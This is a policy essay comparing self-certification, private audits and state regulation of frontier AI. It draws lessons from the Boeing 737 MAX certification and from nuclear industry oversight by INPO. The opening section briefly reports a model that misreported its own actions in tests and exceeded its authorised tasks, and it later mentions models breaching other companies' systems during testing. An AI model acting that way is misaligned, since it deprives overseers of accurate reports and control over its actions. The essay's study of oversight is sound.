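# Private Assurance and Public Regulation of Frontier AI as Capabilities Grow

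## The tasks of oversight and who can carry them out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Private assurance is the checking of these models by non-state bodies (the developer itself, an industry body, an insurer or a hired auditor). Public regulation consists of rules that a state sets and can enforce by imposing a penalty, refusing permission or taking a product off the market. In the United States, developers still do most of the checking themselves. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much of this the state should take over, and whether its share should grow as the models become more capable and more people rely on them. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, company accounts and medical devices faced versions of the same problem decades earlier.

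In September 2026 OpenAI was about a month from launching GPT-6.1 Astra, which it meant to build into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. In internal tests, the model then showed more of what the company called deceptive behaviour than the previous model had. It misreported what it had done in some tests, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had set that bar and run the tests itself. Earlier the same month it had released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own rules. Both decisions may have been right, but in each case the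 company that stood to earn money from the model decided whether it was safe enough.

### Six tasks

"Who decides?" is really several questions, because oversight of a product like this involves at least six jobs:

1. Setting acceptable risk: saying how much harm, at what likelihood, the public should put up with in return for the product's benefits.
2. Writing standards: turning that judgement into requirements that a developer can meet and an examiner can check.
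3. Testing: measuring the model, its safeguards and the company's practices against the standards.
4. Deciding on release: allowing the model out, holding it back, or allowing it with restrictions. The same decision arises when a company starts using a model internally.
5. Supervising the checkers: making sure that whoever tests is competent and independent, and removing those who are not.
6. Investigating and enforcing: finding out what went wrong after a failure, and imposing consequences.

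Whether a task should be private or public is a separate question for each of the six. In company accounting, for example, private firms examine the books, while public authorities write the rules and punish bad auditors. Early in the AI debate, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a similar separation in *Frontier AI Regulation*, treating setting standards, giving regulators visibility into developers' activities, and enforcing compliance as three distinct building blocks. For enforcement alone, they considered options from voluntary certification to a state licence.

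Mixed arrangements already exist, sometimes by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that OpenAI later said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but that AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. The government took part in testing but not in the release decision, so the public had only the company's word on the version it received. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different mixture in an essay of 30 November 2026, calling for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license" (quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The government would require the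 testing, but agencies, licensed organizations or both could carry it out.

### What developers do now

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name the dangerous abilities they will look for, set capability thresholds (levels of measured ability, for instance in cyberattack or biology, at which stricter safeguards begin) and say what they will do when a model crosses one. Company staff first test whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers also invite selected outsiders, including government institutes and specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, to run their own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed this outside work as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. When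 developers granted more access, they used confidential, one-off contracts that let them influence the evaluation's timing and scope and what the evaluator could publish.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for example by re-running a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold. Robustness means testing the same safety claim by methods the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks, as when biosecurity specialists design a test for it. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, but the Forum recommends adding robustness work for a model closer to one.

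This is a sensible description of a service to developers. The developer decides when to bring in the assessor and how deeply the assessor may look, and none of the three functions includes the power to stop a release. The Forum acknowledges that outside assessment complements internal processes and does not replace them. It also concedes that few organisations can do the work and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Of the six tasks, outsiders share in the testing and the company keeps almost everything else, including setting the acceptable risk in a document it can rewrite.

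### The range of arrangements

Other industries have tried many ways of arranging the checks, and most of them fall under one of six types.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The maker | OpenAI tests GPT-6.1 Astra against its own bar |
| Industry body | An organisation the companies run jointly | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reviews its members' plants in the United States |
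| Hired auditor | An outside firm that the company chooses and pays | Underwriters Laboratories tests consumer products for makers who want its certificate |
| State-licensed auditor | A private body that needs the state's authorization | Notified bodies assess medical devices before sale in the EU |
| Delegation | Private persons or firms doing part of the regulator's checking, under its supervision | Boeing employees approve some aircraft design work on behalf of the US aviation regulator |
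| Direct state testing | The state's own staff | The US road safety agency drives cars with crash-test dummies into walls |

The table does not rank the arrangements from lax to strict. The law can require a company to hire an auditor, as it does for companies listed on a stock exchange, which still choose and pay the audit firm. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts proved false, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Delegation is near the public end of the table, yet they count the Boeing 737 MAX disasters among the consequences of too much deference to the manufacturer. Direct testing by the state goes furthest when the state also takes on other tasks. In crash testing, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares with AI, government researchers also publish the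 data and set the national standards.

### The case for public control

A long-standing argument for regulation is that products can harm people who never bought them. Anderljung and colleagues applied it to frontier AI, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and that models or their abilities can spread beyond anyone's control. A company that counts only its own losses will accept more of this risk than the people exposed to it would. The paper concluded that self-regulation is "unlikely to provide sufficient protection", which is notable because its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper cautions that each listed author need not endorse all of it.

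A second argument is that customers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, because much of the evidence about whether a model is safe is confidential. Some of that secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But it lets a careless developer make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. This is a strong argument for outside examination, though a private auditor with deep enough access could do it as well as a government examiner. It also supports making examination mandatory, because a voluntary scheme burdens the developers who join and leaves the public exposed to those who don't.

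Conflicts of interest are easier to see. A developer competes on speed while also judging whether its own model is too dangerous to sell, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Companies do sometimes act against their short-term interest. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks, a delay he called costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But companies can stop showing such restraint whenever they like, and no competitor has to follow them.

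The argument from democratic authority is the hardest to answer by improving private audits, though it seems the vaguest to readers who focus on measurement. Tests might show that a model makes a certain kind of attack somewhat easier, but they cannot show that the public ought to bear that extra risk for the sake of better medicine or cheaper software. Under the safety frameworks, a company makes this judgement for everyone else, and no amount of technical skill gives it a special right to do so.

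### The case for private work

Brundage and colleagues accept that governments should set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. They want private bodies to do the auditing because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. An audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Some of the group work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, and so have an interest in private auditing, but the difficulty they describe is real.

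The US government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 it hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since then. An agency in that position will find it hard to compete on pay with a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at around $1.3 trillion shortly after its listing. But Britain's institute is also a state body, and Transformer credits it with "immense technical expertise". Governments that spend more can evidently hire more skilled people, so the shortage of expertise is partly a choice.

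Developers' own staff know their systems best, and an auditor under contract can see things that a company would hesitate to give a government. But AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 shows that any examiner, public or private, can run into problems when its access depends on the company's goodwill. A legislature can fix this by giving the examiner a right of access, but private auditors cannot compel access without such a law.

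More funding would not answer the objection that state testing is open to political interference. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally, and critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more funds. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Spreading the work over several private auditors makes it harder for any one government to suppress a result, although auditors who depend on developers for their income are open to pressure from them.

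### What changes as models become more capable

As AI models grow more capable, the cases for public regulation and private assurance both get stronger. If a model can do more damage, more people outside the company have a stake in whether it is released, so a public authority has a stronger claim to make that decision. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposed AI Assurance Levels grade audits by how much access auditors have and how much confidence the results give, want scrutiny to rise in proportion to capability. But the same progress brings new kinds of systems and failures and tends to widen the gap between what developers and regulators know, so the state may become less able to decide well.

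The tasks can largely be divided by what they require. Setting acceptable risk and enforcing the rules mainly require authority, so they go to the state. Testing requires skill and access, so specialists do it, wherever they work. Supervising the testers is harder to assign because it requires both authority and skill. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a reviewer who may have to notice that a cybersecurity test measures puzzle-solving and is a poor guide to real attacks. Only someone who could have designed a better test is likely to notice this. A government that leaves all testing to private firms may in time employ nobody who can judge their work, and some direct testing by the state is probably worth having for that reason alone.

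Capability should also be distinguished from societal impact, meaning how many people use a system and how much essential services depend on it. Either can grow without the other. GPT-6.1 Astra was among the most capable models OpenAI had built when the company shelved it, but it had no public users. A model without public users can still do harm, as when models from several developers breached other companies' systems during testing in 2026. Societal impact can also grow while a model's capability stays the same, as hospitals, banks and government offices build the model into their daily work. An outage or hidden flaw then affects far more people.

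*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reflects this difference in its discussion of thresholds for regulation. A law can cover developers according to the computing power spent on a model, which is a rough stand-in for capability, or according to the model's downstream effect, measured in users. A threshold based only on computing power would miss an old model that half the health service relies on, and one based only on users would miss a powerful model still inside the laboratory. Dangerous abilities are a reason to test before release and before internal use, whereas wide dependence makes it more important to collect reports of harm afterwards, which the California report also recommends. The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal is broad, but it leaves society's growing dependence on AI outside the risks its audits are designed to cover, so if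 private auditors follow that design, somebody else will have to monitor this dependence.

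## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Dario Amodei has held up as a model for an AI regulator, leaves most of the checking of new aircraft to the companies that build them. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own planes, according to FAA data cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). American airlines built an exceptional safety record under this system. The FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way, and two of those planes crashed within five months of each other, killing everyone on board.

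### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An American manufacturer needs the FAA's approval at three points. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane is safe to fly as it leaves the factory. For a type certificate, the manufacturer writes plans for showing that the design meets the FAA's safety standards, then does the analysis, inspections and tests. The FAA authorises the official flight tests, and its own test pilots take part. A separate FAA group decides what training pilots will need. Officials say that the applicant shows compliance and the FAA finds it, though the FAA can delegate much of the finding.

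A manufacturer that changes an existing plane can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then reviews mainly the changes and the areas they affect. Boeing did this for the MAX, the twelfth derivative of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967, and so avoided some newer requirements. For example, the FAA agreed to let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings, because installing one would be impractical and expensive.

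People still disagree about how much this shortcut mattered. A committee that the Transportation Secretary set up after the crashes asked a wide range of experts whether a new certificate would have produced a safer plane, and reported that they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", and the House committee's staff also thought a full review might have caught more. But even the Secretary's committee wanted the FAA to look harder at how a changed part interacts with the rest of the plane and with its crew, which is what went wrong on the MAX.

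### From individual designees to company units

The FAA has delegated some of its checking for more than half a century. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, known as designees, who worked for a manufacturer or as independent consultants. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company can choose the members of its own certification unit with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 designees, who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them.

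The FAA had good reasons to delegate. Its staff was small for the volume of work, and aircraft were becoming more complicated. A manufacturer's engineers also know their own product better than a visiting inspector, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason. Cost was presumably another reason, since manufacturers fund hundreds of specialist posts that the public would otherwise have to pay for. Company units were expected to save the agency even more time, because Boeing's managers and advisers would filter the designees' questions before they reached FAA engineers. The FAA meant to leave well-understood, low-risk designs to the companies and concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

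The results looked excellent for a long time. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year between 2010 and 2018, and one passenger died in that whole period. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed, so we can't tell from these figures how much credit delegation deserves. They do show that flying can be very safe when manufacturers do most of the checking. But they give poor early warning of a bad design. Neither MAX crash counts against the American record, because foreign airlines were flying both planes. Two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign regulators about "one fatality in 10 years".

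### The flight-control software

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them differently, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

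On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading made MCAS push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

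Formally, the FAA kept most of the six oversight tasks. It decided what risk was acceptable, wrote the standards, issued the type certificate on 8 March 2017, supervised the designees and could penalise Boeing. But it delegated much of the testing and the evaluation of the results. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. MCAS was new software that could move the plane's controls without a command from the pilot, the kind of feature the FAA had meant to review itself. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes and that the House committee quotes.

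Boeing had worked to make MCAS look less new than it was. At a meeting in June 2013, its employees agreed to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed. Boeing later told the House committee that the employees had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the meeting record shows that the name was for internal use. Neither Boeing nor the FAA later classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

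In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. He judged the result "catastrophic". Four designees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a designee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 a designee asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Both problems later contributed to the loss of both planes. Colleagues at Boeing explained the concerns away, and the FAA never heard about them.

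In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA to remove mentions of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the FAA office that supervised Boeing learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. FAA test pilots who had taken part in flights that the redesign affected did know about it, but they did not tell the other offices.

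Much of Boeing's silence broke no rule. Designees had no general duty to pass on their concerns, and Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view of the process in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Although Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

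### How pressure reached the designees

The designees worked for Boeing, which was hurrying to catch up with a competing Airbus plane. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. They also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots on the new model, so their staff had a reason to play down anything unfamiliar in the design.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its designees. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the House committee's staff that they had known about the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. The survey results don't prove that any designee approved something unsafe to please a manager, but they help explain why concerns stayed inside the company.

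The unit's structure made it even harder to speak up. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, designees could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to clarify technical points about showing compliance. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees under the older system expected to lose their livelihoods if they did not make the decisions the FAA would have made, and he thought this check was gone. The FAA can still remove designees but seldom does, and in one earlier case it took more than three years to remove a man whose work had concerned it.

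Boeing also had influence within the FAA. At least twice, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on Boeing's larger 787.

### The office that supervised Boeing

In 2019 the FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That is roughly one engineer for every 60 designees. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that these engineers may have been too far from the work on the MAX to judge whether it met the rules.

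The FAA had received several warnings. In 2011 the inspector general reported that the agency had not properly trained its engineers to enforce the rules under the new system, and in 2015 that it had no reliable way to work out how many staff it needed. FAA inspectors often found paperwork errors when they should have been looking for dangerous designs. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. Their fear that audits after the event would miss an unsafe design turned out to be justified, although unions also have an interest in protecting jobs.

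Enforcement was weak too. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open investigations of Boeing, and it settled them all in an agreement under which Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it failed to improve. These were small sums for a company whose gross profit was close to $20 billion in 2018. The agreement also required the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit to stop advocating for the company, so the FAA knew about the conflict of interest before it certified the MAX.

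After the crashes, the FAA surveyed its safety staff. Of the respondents who worked in aircraft certification, 54 percent said that the agency did not delegate appropriately. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

### What the FAA took back, and what it has returned

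The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept company units but closed several gaps the MAX had exposed. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves new members of the units, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. For critical design features, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating the finding of compliance.

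In a statement by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, promised to press the FAA to carry out the Act without delay. That month, the inspector general wrote that "much work remains", according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms* (Airfreight.news) reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources and had yet to put thorough oversight of Boeing's designees in place. The FAA needed years to hire and train experienced engineers, even though Congress could change its duties at once.

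On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA temporarily grounded similar planes, sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited MAX production to 38 a month. Unlike the MCAS fault, which was in the design, this one was in manufacturing. At the time, FAA inspectors, not Boeing's designees, were issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX. They still didn't catch the missing bolts, which suggests that an inspection at the end of production can't make up for poor control earlier on.

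The FAA has since returned that final check to Boeing. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, and from September 2025 it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, alternating weeks with the agency. (Boeing had lost the right to certify individual 787s in 2022 because of production quality problems.) The FAA (2026) announced that quality findings from Boeing's weeks and its own were comparable over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority for all aircraft of both models. The agency says it will continue its inspections and audits and have its inspectors spend more time on risks earlier in production. In *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, Shepardson (2026) called the decision a significant milestone for a company trying to build more planes.

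Alternating weeks was a sensible way to decide whether to trust a company again, because it gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's. The FAA could do this only because it still had inspectors who were able to do the job. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks, so the results may not predict what Boeing will do once the comparison has ended. Also, an airworthiness certificate mainly confirms that a plane matches a design the FAA has already approved. The planes that crashed could have passed this check, since MCAS was part of the approved design. Eight months of good production figures are therefore weak evidence that Boeing's designees would now speak up about a dangerous design.

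### Did delegation fail, or supervision?

Someone who blames delegation itself can point first to the designees, some of whom saw the dangers of MCAS years before the crashes. That information stayed within Boeing, and the company's survey and the 2015 settlement suggest why. On this view, the FAA asked people to police the company that paid them, and more supervisors would not have removed the conflict of interest. The House committee's staff leaned toward this view when they wrote of "excessive" delegation and "inherent" conflicts of interest.

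But the conflict of interest was much older than the MAX. Many earlier designees were also paid by manufacturers, and delegation continued through decades in which flying became much safer. The committee investigated only Boeing's unit, so its findings can't show that units at other companies fail. If delegation alone explained the crashes, we would expect more planes to have failed as the MAX did.

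Other findings count against the FAA's supervision. The agency handed over the safety documents on its own initiative. It had too few experienced engineers to follow the work, and it removed MCAS from the manual without asking what the software could now do. One of its offices knew about the redesign while others made decisions without knowing about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA could not independently judge how well Boeing had used its authority over MCAS. According to the House committee, FAA specialists with the full details would probably have seen that the software could overpower the other flight controls. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but it is plausible because Boeing's own designees had noticed related problems.

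This second explanation accounts for more of what happened, with two qualifications. First, the way the FAA delegated work helped to weaken its supervision. The agency put Boeing's managers between the designees and its own engineers, which saved time but lost it one of its best sources of information about new designs. Second, expertise alone would not have been enough. The FAA recognised that the 787's lithium batteries were a novel risk and wrote nine special conditions for them, but its review missed a flaw in Boeing's safety assessment, and two batteries failed in January 2013, causing fire and smoke. In the rudder-cable and lightning cases, FAA managers overruled staff who had the relevant knowledge. Taking work back from the company did not guarantee independence either. While the FAA was preparing to let the MAX fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's own simulator tests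 of how pilots react when MCAS fails, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

A regulator that delegates therefore still needs staff who could do the work themselves, and managers who will listen to them. It has to recognise which parts of a product are new before it can decide which work not to delegate, and later it has to notice what a company's safety assessment leaves out. The FAA could not do this for MCAS, partly because it relied on Boeing to tell it how new the software was. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it let developers decide which of a model's abilities outsiders should examine.

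*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes aviation as a field in which public bodies are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. But manufacturers approved 94 percent of certification work in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless a company's designees count as part of the FAA, as in a sense they do under the law. The paper compares nine auditing systems without measuring how well any of them worked, so it can't settle whether aviation has the right balance of public and private involvement. Its advice to governments nevertheless fits what happened at Boeing. It recommends that public AI institutes carry out the most critical examinations themselves, partly so that their staff can learn from the work, and estimates that the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for the job.

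## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear plants have two sets of inspectors. One works for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine an owner or shut down a plant. The other works for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the plant owners founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and still fund. INPO's inspectors hold plants to a higher standard than the law does and keep the results private. They have no public powers, unlike Boeing's designees, who did part of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

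### The accident and the founding of INPO

Before 1979, utilities did most of the safety work and the government checked their paperwork. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made each utility responsible for building and running its plants properly, while the regulator wrote rules, issued licences and inspected the plants. *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants*, which summarises a 1978 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors spent much of their time on site reading documents and the utilities' own audit reports, and did little independent testing. When someone found a construction fault, the contractor normally decided how to fix it, fixed it and approved the repair.

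In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released some radiation and cost billions of dollars in damage, cleanup and lawsuits. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, and it told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities' *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed a body that would set industry-wide benchmarks, evaluate plants independently and pass on operating experience. By the end of 1980 every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined the institute (INPO). Five years later it had more than 400 employees.

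The NRC expanded its own work over the same period. It required better control rooms and more operator training, inspected plants more often, and asked for more detailed reports of abnormal events.

### How INPO works

INPO sends a team to each plant about once every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The team includes people on loan from other utilities. It watches operators and maintenance crews at work and compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives, which are broader and more demanding than the NRC's rules. INPO lets each utility decide how to meet the objectives.

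At the end of the visit the team presents its findings to the utility's top executives, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating. In the 1980s the worst rating was 5. If a plant did badly, INPO was likely to make an early return visit, send a smaller team to check on progress, and have its president write letters to the utility's chief executive.

INPO concentrates on chief executives because it cannot issue orders. Its board consists of chief executives and other senior managers, and Wallace, in a presentation on INPO, lists full attendance at its annual conference among the things the system depends on. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, that its president showed the chief executives at these gatherings how each of their companies had scored. The head of a badly run utility then had to face colleagues who believed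 that an accident at his plant could ruin them too.

The public never sees the ratings. When GAO examined the system, INPO sent its evaluation reports to the utilities and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities sponsor. NRC inspectors stationed at a plant had to read the report but could not keep a copy or base regulatory action on it. INPO officials told GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and push utilities to defend themselves instead of improving. That is plausible, but about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. Walsh, who co-chaired a citizens' group opposed to a plant in New York State, complained that an industry watchdog was replacing the public scrutiny that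 the law guarantees.

Insurance adds some financial pressure. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), NEIL required INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover, and insurers still refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to insure a reactor and at what price. The NRC is the last resort. Utilities must report significant safety problems to it whether or not INPO has found them, and INPO can press a stubborn company to show INPO's findings to the NRC.

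### Peach Bottom

INPO used all of these methods at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Most of this account comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline and told the company's leaders that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and he sent another letter after the company's managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 he met the top two executives privately about a mistake with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. INPO evaluated the plant again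 that October, saw some improvement and improved the rating from 5 to 4. By then the company had drawn up two improvement plans in response to criticism from INPO and the NRC, and at the end of the year it reorganised the management of its nuclear plants. But Austin later conceded that these efforts had not changed attitudes at Peach Bottom.

The NRC had no more success at first. NRC records list three fines in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. The agency's most senior staff official wrote to the chief executive in June 1986, and its chairman met him in November. Then the NRC learned from General Electric engineers that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional, and they had already told its managers, to no effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Its *Safety Evaluation Report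 on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives the reason that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

The shutdown made the company more willing to listen to INPO, but not much more willing to agree with it. At the chief executive's request, INPO set up a panel of industry advisers, and the board committee asked Pate for a briefing. But the company's leaders kept blaming the plant's operators. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman rebuked them at a public meeting, and his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard the chairman give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO rated the plant 5 again that month. When its team presented further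 findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

In his letter to the board committee, Pate held Philadelphia Electric's leaders responsible. He also had INPO ask the company to share the letter with every director, NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. By the time of an NRC briefing on restarting the plant, the company had a new chairman and chief executive.

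INPO had identified the right problem at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the company fix it. That took a government order. INPO did not refer the plant to the NRC until nine months after the agency had closed it, and Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Insurance does not seem to have helped much either. The company had agreed in November 1984 that NEIL should get INPO's reports, yet Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer. Peer pressure may well have worked at other plants, where success would have left less of a public record.

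### Did the plants become safer?

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether safety improved, so researchers look at smaller events. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studies unplanned shutdowns at 47 American plants between 1976 and 1991. Most of these shutdowns begin with a scram, a sudden halt of the reactor that puts great stress on equipment and creates another occasion on which safety systems could fail. The paper uses records of 5,349 periods of operation to estimate the hazard of an unplanned shutdown, which is the risk at each moment that a running plant will have one. Its model accounts for how long the plant had been running, how recently it had refuelled, the length of its previous outage and whether it was in its first year of service.

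The average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The fall over the whole period was statistically significant in 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant became significantly worse. Most of the plants that improved had started with high risks. Neither reactor at Peach Bottom improved significantly.

It is hard to tell how much of the industry's improvement was due to INPO. Rees gave it much of the credit, although he thought it needed the NRC's power behind it. His book explains how peer pressure can change a company, but case studies and interviews cannot measure how much of the improvement that pressure caused. David and colleagues don't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, and their abstract describes the reforms as "NRC-led". Every utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare with members. The two bodies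 also pushed for many of the same things, such as training. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators for training in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

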